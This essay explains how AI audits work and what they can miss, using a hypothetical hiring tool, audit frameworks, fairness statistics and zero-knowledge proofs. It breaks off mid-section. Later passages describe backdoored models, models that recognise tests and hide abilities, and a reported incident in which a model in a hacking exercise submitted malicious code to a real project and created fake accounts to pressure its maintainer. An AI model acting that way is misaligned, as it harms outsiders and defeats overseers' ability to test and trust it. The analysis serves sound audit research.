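Jacovi and colleagues set a very high standard for an audit's result. They want a guarantee that only a system capable of keeping the contract can pass. The test data must represent real use, and the measure must represent the contract. For example, an auditor who checks only that a tool selects men and women at equal rates could pass one that ranks the men carefully and the women at random. In her 2009 speech *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill adds that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because their claims fail if others see through them. A company may therefore have prepared for its audit.

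Truthful reporting matters because most people who rely on an audit can't repeat it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give non-experts warranted trust in a system. But they point out that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about trust between people, and that the expert may have nothing to lose if the system fails. An auditor paid by the vendor may also be worse off for reporting a failure.

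A finding can go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. If the employer starts advertising abroad, the tool will rank people whose qualifications are unlike any in the test data. The final condition fails if recruiters ignore a bad report or treat a pass on a narrow test as a general endorsement.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

An example with invented figures shows why the first condition matters. Suppose 1,000 hiring tools are on the market and 700 are sound, meaning that they keep the contract in question. An audit passes 95 per cent of the sound tools, or 665. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the 300 unsound tools also pass.

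| Unsound tools that pass | All tools that pass | Chance that a tool is sound after a pass | Chance that a tool is sound after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (80%) | 905 | 73% | 37% |
| 120 (40%) | 785 | 85% | 16% |
| 30 (10%) | 695 | 96% | 11% |

Before any audit, a recruiter should be 70 per cent confident that a tool is sound. A pass from the most lenient audit should raise her confidence by only about three points, even though that audit passes sound tools as often as the others do. So when an auditor advertises that it almost never fails a good product, she learns little about how much to trust its approval.

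A pass is also weaker evidence when fewer of the tools on the market are sound. If only 300 of the 1,000 tools were sound, the audit in the middle row would pass 285 sound tools and 280 unsound ones, so a tool that passed would have only about an even chance of being sound.

Dishonest reporting makes a pass weaker evidence, just as lenient testing does. If the auditor in the middle row reported one in four failures as passes, confidence after a reported pass should fall from 85 to 80 per cent.

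A vendor can also weaken the evidence without any auditor lying. Suppose it hires three auditors of the middle kind, who make mistakes independently, and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. An unsound tool fails all three audits about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so it gets at least one pass 78 per cent of the time. Nearly all sound tools get one too. About 935 tools would then have a pass to publish, of which 700 would be sound, so confidence in a tool with a published pass should fall from 85 per cent to about 75.

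The loss comes from hiding the failures. If the vendor had to publish all three results, a tool with three passes would have a 97 per cent chance of being sound, and a tool with one pass and two failures would have about a 4 per cent chance. A reader who sees only the published pass can't tell these two tools apart. It also matters whether the auditors are independent of one another. If all three used the same flawed test and always agreed, the vendor would gain nothing by trying three, but readers would also learn nothing extra from seeing all three results.

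Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring warranted trust by recording how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and recording their trust again. The size of the change shows how far their trust depends on the system's quality. Suppose one recruiter in five uses a tool only if it passes the middle audit, and the rest use it regardless. Replacing a sound tool with an unsound one cuts the chance of a pass from 95 to 40 per cent, but the expected share of recruiters using the tool falls by only 11 percentage points, a fifth of the 55-point drop in the chance of a pass.

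Even the strictest audit in the table passes 30 unsound tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust with as little danger as possible from trust with no danger, and no audit can remove the danger entirely. O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

### Whether the public needs to judge audits

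Applicants rarely see an audit report, and few could interpret one. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that they shouldn't need to. Much of the research on trust in AI is about a user deciding whether to trust one particular system, but members of the public encounter many systems, often without knowing it, and usually can't opt out. Knowles and Richards think the public can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, along with the rules, auditors and regulators that surround it. They call this "AI-as-an-institution".

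Knowles and Richards use the sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of institutions to work out what must be in place around an audit. Auditors need a shared language so that they agree on, for example, what counts as evidence of fairness. The sector needs norms, which lose their legitimacy if people who break them go unpunished. Auditors and regulators also need enough power to examine systems and enforce their decisions. Knowles and Richards suggest building up something like case law, in which decisions about earlier systems guide auditors who examine new ones.

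On this view, developers should write documentation for auditors. Some researchers have compared AI documentation to nutrition labels, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use it that way. They suggest that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves. They would still let people challenge AI systems in court.

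The arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose a regulator bans every tool that fails the audit in the middle row of the table. Of the 785 tools left, 85 per cent are sound. Because the regulator has already acted on the findings, an applicant who trusts whatever tool an employer uses will be right as often as one who reads every report and trusts only the tools that passed.

But her trust in the regulator must still depend on whether it does its job. If it stops banning tools that fail, the proportion of sound tools drops back to 70 per cent, and she needs some way to find that out. New York City's law on hiring tools has rules and penalties, but the state comptroller judged its enforcement ineffective. Applicants who knew only about the rules and penalties would not have guessed this.

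Knowles and Richards therefore want enforcement to be visible. Regulators and companies should publicly acknowledge when they find a harmful system and withdraw it, and certified companies should explain how rigorous their certification was. This is sensible, but visible enforcement can still be superficial. A regulator might announce bans on a few obscure tools and leave the popular ones alone. Knowles and Richards also base their model on sociological theory and do not test whether people trust AI more where enforcement works.

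### Procedures that produce comfort

O'Neill is more sceptical about adding procedures. Her 2002 BBC radio lectures followed two decades in which British governments had imposed targets, audits and league tables on schools, hospitals and other public services. In her view, officials chose many of the indicators because they were easy to measure. If one exam board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to choose it even if its syllabus is worse. Hospitals have a reason to prioritise the procedures that shorten waiting lists fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. A hiring vendor could likewise adjust its scores until women's selection rate met the auditor's threshold, without getting better at recognising qualified women.

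Even accurate evidence may be useless to the people who need it if they can't understand it. O'Neill's example is the consent form that patients sign before treatment. The doctors may well be trustworthy, but many patients can't understand the form, so it gives them no basis for deciding. She thinks patients might trust the doctors more after a simplified but honest account of what will happen. An audit report full of statistical terms could leave an applicant in the same position.

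O'Neill also points out that over twenty or thirty years, accountability grew stricter while polls reported falling trust. She suggests that anyone who saw this pattern elsewhere would suspect that the remedy was wrong. The trend is weak evidence, because scandals may have caused both the stricter rules and the loss of trust. O'Neill herself doubted the polls in 2002, noting that people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and get cross about delays. Her account of how procedures go wrong is more persuasive.

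In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power studies the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from finance into medicine, teaching and environmental management. Verma and colleagues report that Power described auditing in an earlier work as "an active process of making things auditable". They also cite Pentland's view that audits turn something untrustworthy into a form that auditors and the public "can be comfortable with".

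A hiring tool could go through this process without improving. The vendor can't easily prove that its rankings are fair, but it can write a policy, set up an ethics committee and keep minutes. The auditor confirms that the committee met and records a pass, and the employer feels reassured even though nobody has checked the rankings. If sound and unsound vendors keep equally good minutes and both pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass should leave the recruiter's confidence unchanged at 70 per cent.

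This danger may be greater in AI than in finance. Verma and colleagues note that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of older fields, so auditors may be tempted to check paperwork because they know how. Paperwork is still useful, since meeting minutes can show who approved a tool despite a warning. We also can't infer from the argument how many AI audits have become rituals, only that an audit can become one.

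### Evidence that would settle the dispute

O'Neill agrees with Knowles and Richards more than their conclusions suggest. She wants "intelligent accountability", in which organisations explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to assess them. Knowles and Richards also want expert examiners, and neither side thinks publishing more information is enough. They differ over what the public needs. Knowles and Richards think people need to know that someone competent can examine AI and act on the results, while O'Neill wants people to be able to trace a claim to its source and run some checks on it. An applicant who can't check a model could still check who audited it, who paid and whether that auditor has ever given anyone a failing result, if someone publishes these facts.

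O'Neill asks whether any given system of accountability makes people's conduct more trustworthy, and whether it helps others to place and refuse trust intelligently. Researchers could investigate the first question by giving auditors tools with deliberately planted faults and counting how many pass. They could also check whether tools that pass an audit later perform better than tools that fail. To detect the gaming that O'Neill describes, they could compare a vendor's improvement on measures the auditor announced with its improvement on measures the auditor kept secret.

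To answer the second question, researchers could apply something like Jacovi and colleagues' procedure to a whole system of auditing, comparing places or periods in which enforcement differed but publicity about it was similar. If Knowles and Richards are right that the public can trust a working system, trust should be lower where enforcement is weak. If audits are mainly rituals, trust should stay the same as long as reports keep appearing. Experiments with certification labels can test a smaller part of the question, whether people distinguish a meaningful label from an empty one. The participants need something to lose, because Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. A general rise in trust after a country introduces audits would not show which view is right, since both effective audits and comforting rituals could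 cause it.

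## What does an AI audit examine, and how?

A strict audit and a lenient one can result in the same certificate, even though they differ in what the auditors examined, how much access they had and how they judged what they found.

Testing is only part of an AI audit. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, explain that a test shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, while an audit judges whether all the evidence together supports a stated claim. Suppose a vendor of hiring software claims that rewording an application barely changes its score. An engineer can test this by rewording 500 applications and measuring the changes. An auditor must also decide whether those 500 resemble real applications, whether employers use the version the engineer tested, and how large a change would refute the claim.

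### From criteria to follow-up

Auditors start by setting criteria to compare the system with. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a system or company with fixed rules, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. In a compliance audit of the hiring tool, auditors might check whether it meets the four-fifths rule. In a risk audit, they might discover that the tool marks down people with career gaps, even if no rule mentions such gaps.

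Only some qualities have well-developed measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications for ways to score AI systems against the seven European requirements. Fairness had the most advanced measures, and the survey mostly offers starting points for the other six. An auditor can therefore take a fairness measure from the literature but may have to devise and defend her own test of human oversight.

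The choice of measure can also decide the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the same auditing software supported both sides of the dispute over COMPAS. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the data can get whichever answer she prefers, so she should commit to a measure beforehand.

She also has to set the audit's scope, meaning which version of the tool, which jobs and which months it covers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a procedure for companies that audit their own AI, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. It illustrates them with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. Mistakes by the screening tool could separate a family that might have recovered or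 leave a child in danger. Even the photo booth would fail some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is unusual. Auditors can identify these problems before they run any tests, which helps them decide which errors to look for.

Auditors can look for different things depending on their access, and Owotogbe and colleagues describe three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets her inspect the numbers inside the model as well. Outside-the-box access covers the code, data, documents and internal test results. An auditor with only black-box access could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, but she would not find out that the vendor had failed the same test a year earlier and still launched the tool.

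Companies have reason to worry about leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, suggests that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. It also calls for protecting the auditor's tests from the company, because a company that can watch the tests can train its system to pass them.

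The auditor then gathers evidence from tests, records and interviews. Interviews help the auditor find decisions that make sense separately but cause problems together. For example, a vendor's data team might discard short applications to clean up the training data, while another team introduces a shorter form for people who apply by phone. The model would then learn almost nothing about phone applicants.

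Judging the evidence means comparing it with the criteria and stating the limits of what it shows. An image classifier that handles noisy pictures may still fail in fog, so Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to reach similar conclusions.

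The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication. For instance, an auditor might have counted job applicants who withdrew as rejections, and only the company would notice. But the company could also use this stage to bargain over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would therefore limit its input to set points in the process and keep a record of its objections and the auditor's answers.

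The final report should state the scope, anything the auditor excluded and why, how much confidence the conclusions deserve, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. Under the proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

After an audit's findings are published, someone has to check whether the company made the recommended changes, whether the changes worked and whether they caused new problems. A snapshot audit examines a system once or at intervals, while a continuous audit monitors it over time, so it is more likely to catch a fault that appears after an update.

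### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

A company's own staff can carry out an internal audit before a product is finished, while it is still easy to change. They usually have the best access, but their managers can ignore findings that threaten sales. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share the results of these audits, so outsiders have little confidence in them.

In a commissioned third-party audit, such as the audit of pymetrics, the company brings in an outside organisation. Sometimes a law requires this, as New York City's does for hiring tools. A contract gives the auditors access and limits what they may examine and publish.

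Journalists, academics and campaigners carry out uninvited audits, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. The company being audited can't choose their questions or delay their conclusions. But they usually have to work with public records or a system's visible outputs, so they may be able to show that a tool treats two groups differently but not why.

Mökander and colleagues favour collaboration between companies and independent auditors, mainly because developers have the expertise and resources that auditors need. This argument is strong for questions about training data or staff decisions, which outsiders can't see, but weaker for questions the company would prefer to avoid. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend a mix of auditors, since internal teams know the technology best while researchers and users notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

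### The organisation, the model and the application

Many hiring vendors don't train their own models. They may adapt another company's large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Mökander and colleagues therefore propose audits at three levels.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditors review how it manages risks, reconstruct how it developed the model and establish who is responsible for what. They need access to the company's premises, documents and staff.

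A model audit examines the model itself after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. This is difficult because the auditors don't know how people will use it. Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring general characteristics that will affect many uses, such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract personal information from the training data. One test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on 38 subjects. A high score is useful evidence of truthfulness, but it doesn't show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

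An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as the hiring tool. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and monitor its effects over time.

The results of each of the three audits are meant to inform the others. If a model audit finds that the model handles unusual English poorly, the vendor of a hiring tool knows not to rely on it for judging cover letters, and the application auditor knows to compare the scores of native and non-native speakers. If the auditor finds a problem, the developer can correct it in the next version of the model. An application audit alone might find the same fault in the hiring tool but leave it in many other products that use the model.

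Mökander and colleagues present this as an early blueprint and deliberately leave open who should conduct the audits and how to make companies act on them.

### What makes a system auditable

Suppose the applicant who came 400th in March complains in November. To find out what happened, an auditor needs a log showing the application as the tool received it, the model's version and settings, the score and what the recruiter did next. The auditor also needs records of where the training data came from, whom the data represent and what the vendor removed. Notes on design decisions are needed to explain why the vendor chose one measure of success over another and who approved the choice. Finally, the auditor needs permission to see these records and a way to question the people who wrote them.

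*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* takes medical devices as a model. American manufacturers must keep a "design history file" that documents each stage of development, including reviews, tests and changes. The file contains a hazard analysis, which the manufacturer updates when it discovers new hazards. How much control a device needs depends on its intended use, so a tongue depressor needs far less than a brain implant. The same principle suits AI, since one algorithm might be used to identify either cats or tumours.

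Software developers often change products quickly and in small steps, and Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry tend to see documentation as slow and optional. Records are especially poor for datasets bought from other companies. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which should help once those rules apply.

Internal auditors can sometimes work with engineers to write missing documents afterwards. These are weaker evidence than notes made at the time, because people may remember better reasons for their decisions than they actually had. Some gaps can't be filled at all. For example, nobody can rerun the March version of the model if the vendor deleted it.

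Outside suppliers create another gap. Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for auditing robustness from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners strongly supported nearly all of them but said the list lacked a requirement for components that someone else controls. For example, a hiring vendor may keep perfect records of its own software and still not know that its supplier changed the underlying model. The survey measured professional opinion, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

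### A fairness audit of the hiring tool

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the hiring tool selects women less often than men. She chooses the four-fifths rule as her criterion and one employer's warehouse jobs as her scope. According to the logs, the tool selected 60 of 200 male applicants (30 per cent) and 44 of 200 female applicants (22 per cent). Dividing 22 by 30 gives 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

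Chance affects this ratio, because another 400 applicants would have produced a slightly different one. The auditor can use a standard approximation to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. If she repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the tool's underlying ratio.

Standard error of the ratio's logarithm = √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.171

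Interval = 0.733 × e^(±1.96 × 0.171) = 0.52 to 1.03

A ratio of 1 means that the tool selects men and women at the same rate. The interval includes 1, so the sample is consistent with equal selection rates, but it is also consistent with the tool selecting women only about half as often as men. The auditor should report that the result is inconclusive, not that the tool is fair.

The same percentages mean much more in a larger sample:

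| | 200 per group | 2,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Women selected | 44 (22%) | 440 (22%) |
| Ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 95% interval | 0.52 to 1.03 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the tool selected both groups equally often | About 7% | Less than 1 in 10 million |

With 2,000 applicants per group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference, so the auditor can be confident that the tool selects women less often. The auditor can't be quite as sure that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths, because the interval still reaches slightly above 0.8.

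According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. For example, if a tool selected 600 of 2,000 men and 500 of 2,000 women, the ratio would be 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb. But if the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap this large would occur by chance only about four times in 10,000.

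The rule's official status may soon change. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, in October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on discrimination at work, was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These guidelines probably contain the four-fifths rule. If they are withdrawn, auditors could still calculate the ratio but would need another justification for the 0.8 threshold.

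A small employer may never have 2,000 applicants per group. Combining applicants for different jobs gives a bigger sample but can mislead. Suppose 100 of the 200 men applied to drive forklifts and 100 to pack boxes, while 20 of the 200 women applied to drive and 180 to pack. If the tool selected 40 per cent of would-be drivers and 20 per cent of would-be packers, regardless of sex, it would select 40 + 20 = 60 men and 8 + 36 = 44 women. The overall ratio of women's to men's selection rates would be 0.73, even though the tool selected men and women equally often for each job. An auditor can notice this only if the logs record which job each person applied for. She might then ask why so few women applied to drive, but that question concerns the employer's advertising more than its software.

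The selection-rate test also doesn't measure whether the ranking predicts job performance. It doesn't show whether the tool overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, how it treats older applicants, or whether the recruiter overrules it. Readers who learn from the report only that the tool "passed a bias audit" may assume the auditor checked all of these.

### Auditing the companies behind frontier AI

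If the hiring tool depends on another company's model, the vendor's auditor may be unable to examine that model properly. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a vendor can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model's developer. Their proposal, published in January 2026, covers frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and good industry practice.

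The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI system deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
- harmful social effects of using AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. They found that the list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately leave broader changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, off the list. Because a frontier audit would focus on safety and security, it would not replace the fairness audit of a hiring tool.

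Unlike most current assessments, the proposed audits would cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which auditors reach a correct conclusion about one part of a company and wrongly extend it to the rest. A developer with a safe public chatbot may also have a riskier model that only its staff can use. The chatbot may become less safe when engineers connect it to new tools, even though the model is unchanged. Parts that are safe alone may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but store its models carelessly, so that a thief could run them without safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

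This requires information that companies don't publish, such as internal risk assessments, incident reports and records of how they use their computers. Some of it should stay confidential, so Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to examine it on the public's behalf.

They also want audit conclusions to expire. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or be reviewed when they changed. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts continuously. These measures address the problem of the recruiter who relies on a report about version 1 after the vendor has switched to version 2. It will be hard to decide which changes matter, because companies update AI systems constantly and the field has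 not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Four levels of assurance

Because some audits are much more thorough than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors have access to more information and rely less on trust.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
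|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | One system, for weeks or a few months, using tests, selected documents and a few interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Feasible now, and the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2: moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months, with deeper access to models, records and staff | That the samples they check are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
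| AAL-3: high | Any system, process or decision, for several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Everything at AAL-3, plus tests for tampering with hardware, surprise inspections and checks by independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

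At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policies and its documents. It can't detect a model the company has concealed.

Auditors at AAL-2 repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff follow its written procedures. They also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and look for signs that it is performing badly to hide what it can do. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud.

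AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception. Auditors would track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 should withstand even a well-funded and determined attempt to deceive auditors. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's word.

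Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With very high uncertainty, they estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon. They also propose ways to pay and accredit auditors.

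An audit's level describes only how thorough the audit was, so a company can't use it as a safety rating. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The level would help readers most when an audit is favourable, because it would show how much the auditor had to assume.

The scheme specifies access, methods and effort, but not how many unsafe companies would pass at each level. Without that information, people can't tell how much a pass should raise their confidence. Deeper access should let auditors catch more, but nobody has measured how much more. There are also few audits to learn from. Brundage and colleagues count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR staff are among their co-authors.

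## What can a competent and honest audit still miss?

Even a skilled and honest auditor can pass a hiring tool that treats applicants badly. She may measure the wrong thing, overlook a rare fault or examine a version that they never encounter. If the tool runs on a capable language model, the model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

### A good score on the wrong measure

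Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are equal, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. But 100 of the women have a gap in their careers, and the tool selects only 10 of them, compared with 50 of the other 100. The auditor has calculated the ratio correctly, yet a woman who took three years off to raise children is a fifth as likely to be selected as a woman without a career gap. Whether this is unjust depends partly on whether a career gap predicts anything about the job, which the ratio doesn't measure.

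*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the tests in advance can make this worse by changing the system's output on the test cases without changing its reasoning.

The best remedy is to give the auditor more control over the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has picked. Auditors should also check that a measure captures the quality it is named after, and that the test resembles real use. For the hiring tool, they could compare smaller groups and interview rejected applicants.

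Ten yes-or-no traits divide applicants into 1,024 groups, so 2,000 applicants would leave an average of about two people in each, too few to compare reliably. The auditor must therefore choose which groups to compare, and someone must still decide which differences are unjust.

Safety is harder to measure than fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulations specify some fairness tests, while much work on AI safety rests on the assumption that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Two auditors who apply the four-fifths rule to the same data should get the same ratio, but they could easily disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was safe.

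### Testing from outside

An application containing 40 yes-or-no facts can take more than a trillion forms, so an auditor with only black-box access has to guess which ones to try. If a fault affects one application in 10,000 and she submits 1,000 at random, she has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A vendor with that fault that handles a million applications a year would misjudge about 100 people.

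When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that this access was unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger, such as backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a particular input appears. Auditors with only black-box access also can't study a system's parts separately. For example, if a filter removed sexist remarks from the hiring tool's written comments, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model behind it had stopped producing them.

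Casper and colleagues therefore recommend deeper access. An auditor who can see a model's internal numbers can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, and use this to search for failures. She can also train the model further to check for harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Documents and training data help her find the causes of failures, such as a dataset with very few older workers. To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer can let auditors run these analyses without letting them copy the model.

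Later evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors is mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools by having an AI agent use each one to look for hidden behaviours planted in models. After further training, the models rarely disclosed these behaviours. The best tools used only inputs and outputs, with supporting software. Tools that examined the model's internals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on one group of models but made little difference on another. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group and 22 per cent on the hardest.

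These results suggest that an auditor with full access could still miss a great deal, but they don't show that deeper access is useless. They compare only tools for examining a model and leave out documents and interviews, which may reveal a fault more directly. The models are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant such behaviours through narrow training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

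Auditors should still run black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. A vendor's documents may describe the tool the vendor meant to build rather than the one it built.

### Systems that change after the audit

Brundage and colleagues say that a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Updates to the system and new uses can cause this. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system, and that people and AI can amplify each other's biases. For example, if the vendor retrains its tool on recruiters' choices, and recruiters mostly choose people the tool ranked highly, a small bias could grow each year.

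The best remedy is for audit conclusions to lapse when the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But some changes in an AI system's behaviour are too gradual to trigger a review.

This remedy also depends on the vendor reporting its changes. A dishonest vendor could show the auditor one system and give customers another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* compares this risk to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. The paper proposes a partial defence that doesn't require the vendor to reveal its model.

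### Proving a result without revealing the model

The defence uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the hiring tool, the statement might be that the approved model gave a particular application a score of 62. The proof would work as follows:

1. **Commit to the model.** The vendor computes a short digital fingerprint of the model and gives it to the auditor. Any change to the model changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. A second fingerprint covers the set of approved inputs.
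2. **Run the check.** Software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications and runs it on the application. For operations that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. **Prove the result.** The vendor produces a small file showing that it knows secret numbers w for which C(x, w) = y. Here C is the rewritten calculation, x is the public information, including the fingerprints, and y is the score.
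4. **Verify the proof.** The auditor's computer checks the file without learning w.

The auditor can check the calculation without repeating it because the software encodes it as polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the auditor checks a point picked at random from about 10⁷⁶, a false calculation would pass by luck less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

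*Show Me You Comply* presents software called ZKMLOps that organises these steps and connects them to existing proof programs. Its example is a bank that must show its credit scores come from an approved model. For a simple scoring model with 110 parameters (adjustable numbers), producing a proof took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the program, and checking it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Running the model without a proof took about five millionths of a second, so proving the result took roughly 100,000 times as long. Proofs for image classifiers with 400,000 to 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds each. The time hardly varied with size because the program padded them all to the same length.

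These times are acceptable for investigating one disputed score, but proving every score would take a lot of computing time. A vendor could instead prove a random sample of scores, though this would weaken the guarantee. If the vendor used an unapproved model for 20 applications, proving one score in ten would detect this 88 per cent of the time, while proving one in a thousand would detect it 2 per cent of the time.

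The paper acknowledges that its proofs apply to a simplified copy of the model with slightly rounded numbers, and that the tests covered only producing individual results, not training. The researchers leave checks of fairness and robustness to future work, although they cite a system called FaaS that verifies fairness measures without revealing the model or its data. They have not yet tried the software in industry, and the largest model they tested is far smaller than a large language model, which can have billions of parameters.

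The most important omission is the "deployment integrity gap". A proof shows that the approved model produces a given score, but the vendor could still run a different model for its customers. Special hardware can attest to which program is running, and it at most roughly doubled the running time in the studies the paper cites. But the auditor must trust the hardware's manufacturer. Even if the hardware works perfectly, it proves only that customers are using the approved model, which may still be unfair.

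### Models that recognise tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a scoring formula, but not for a model that can detect when someone is testing it. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had generated the message "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" in an exchange with safety researchers.

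More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 it gave another of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

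In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this incident in a simulation and included up to 16 additional pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it often said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. But it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developers and users intend, which the researchers think may partly explain its better behaviour.

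They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

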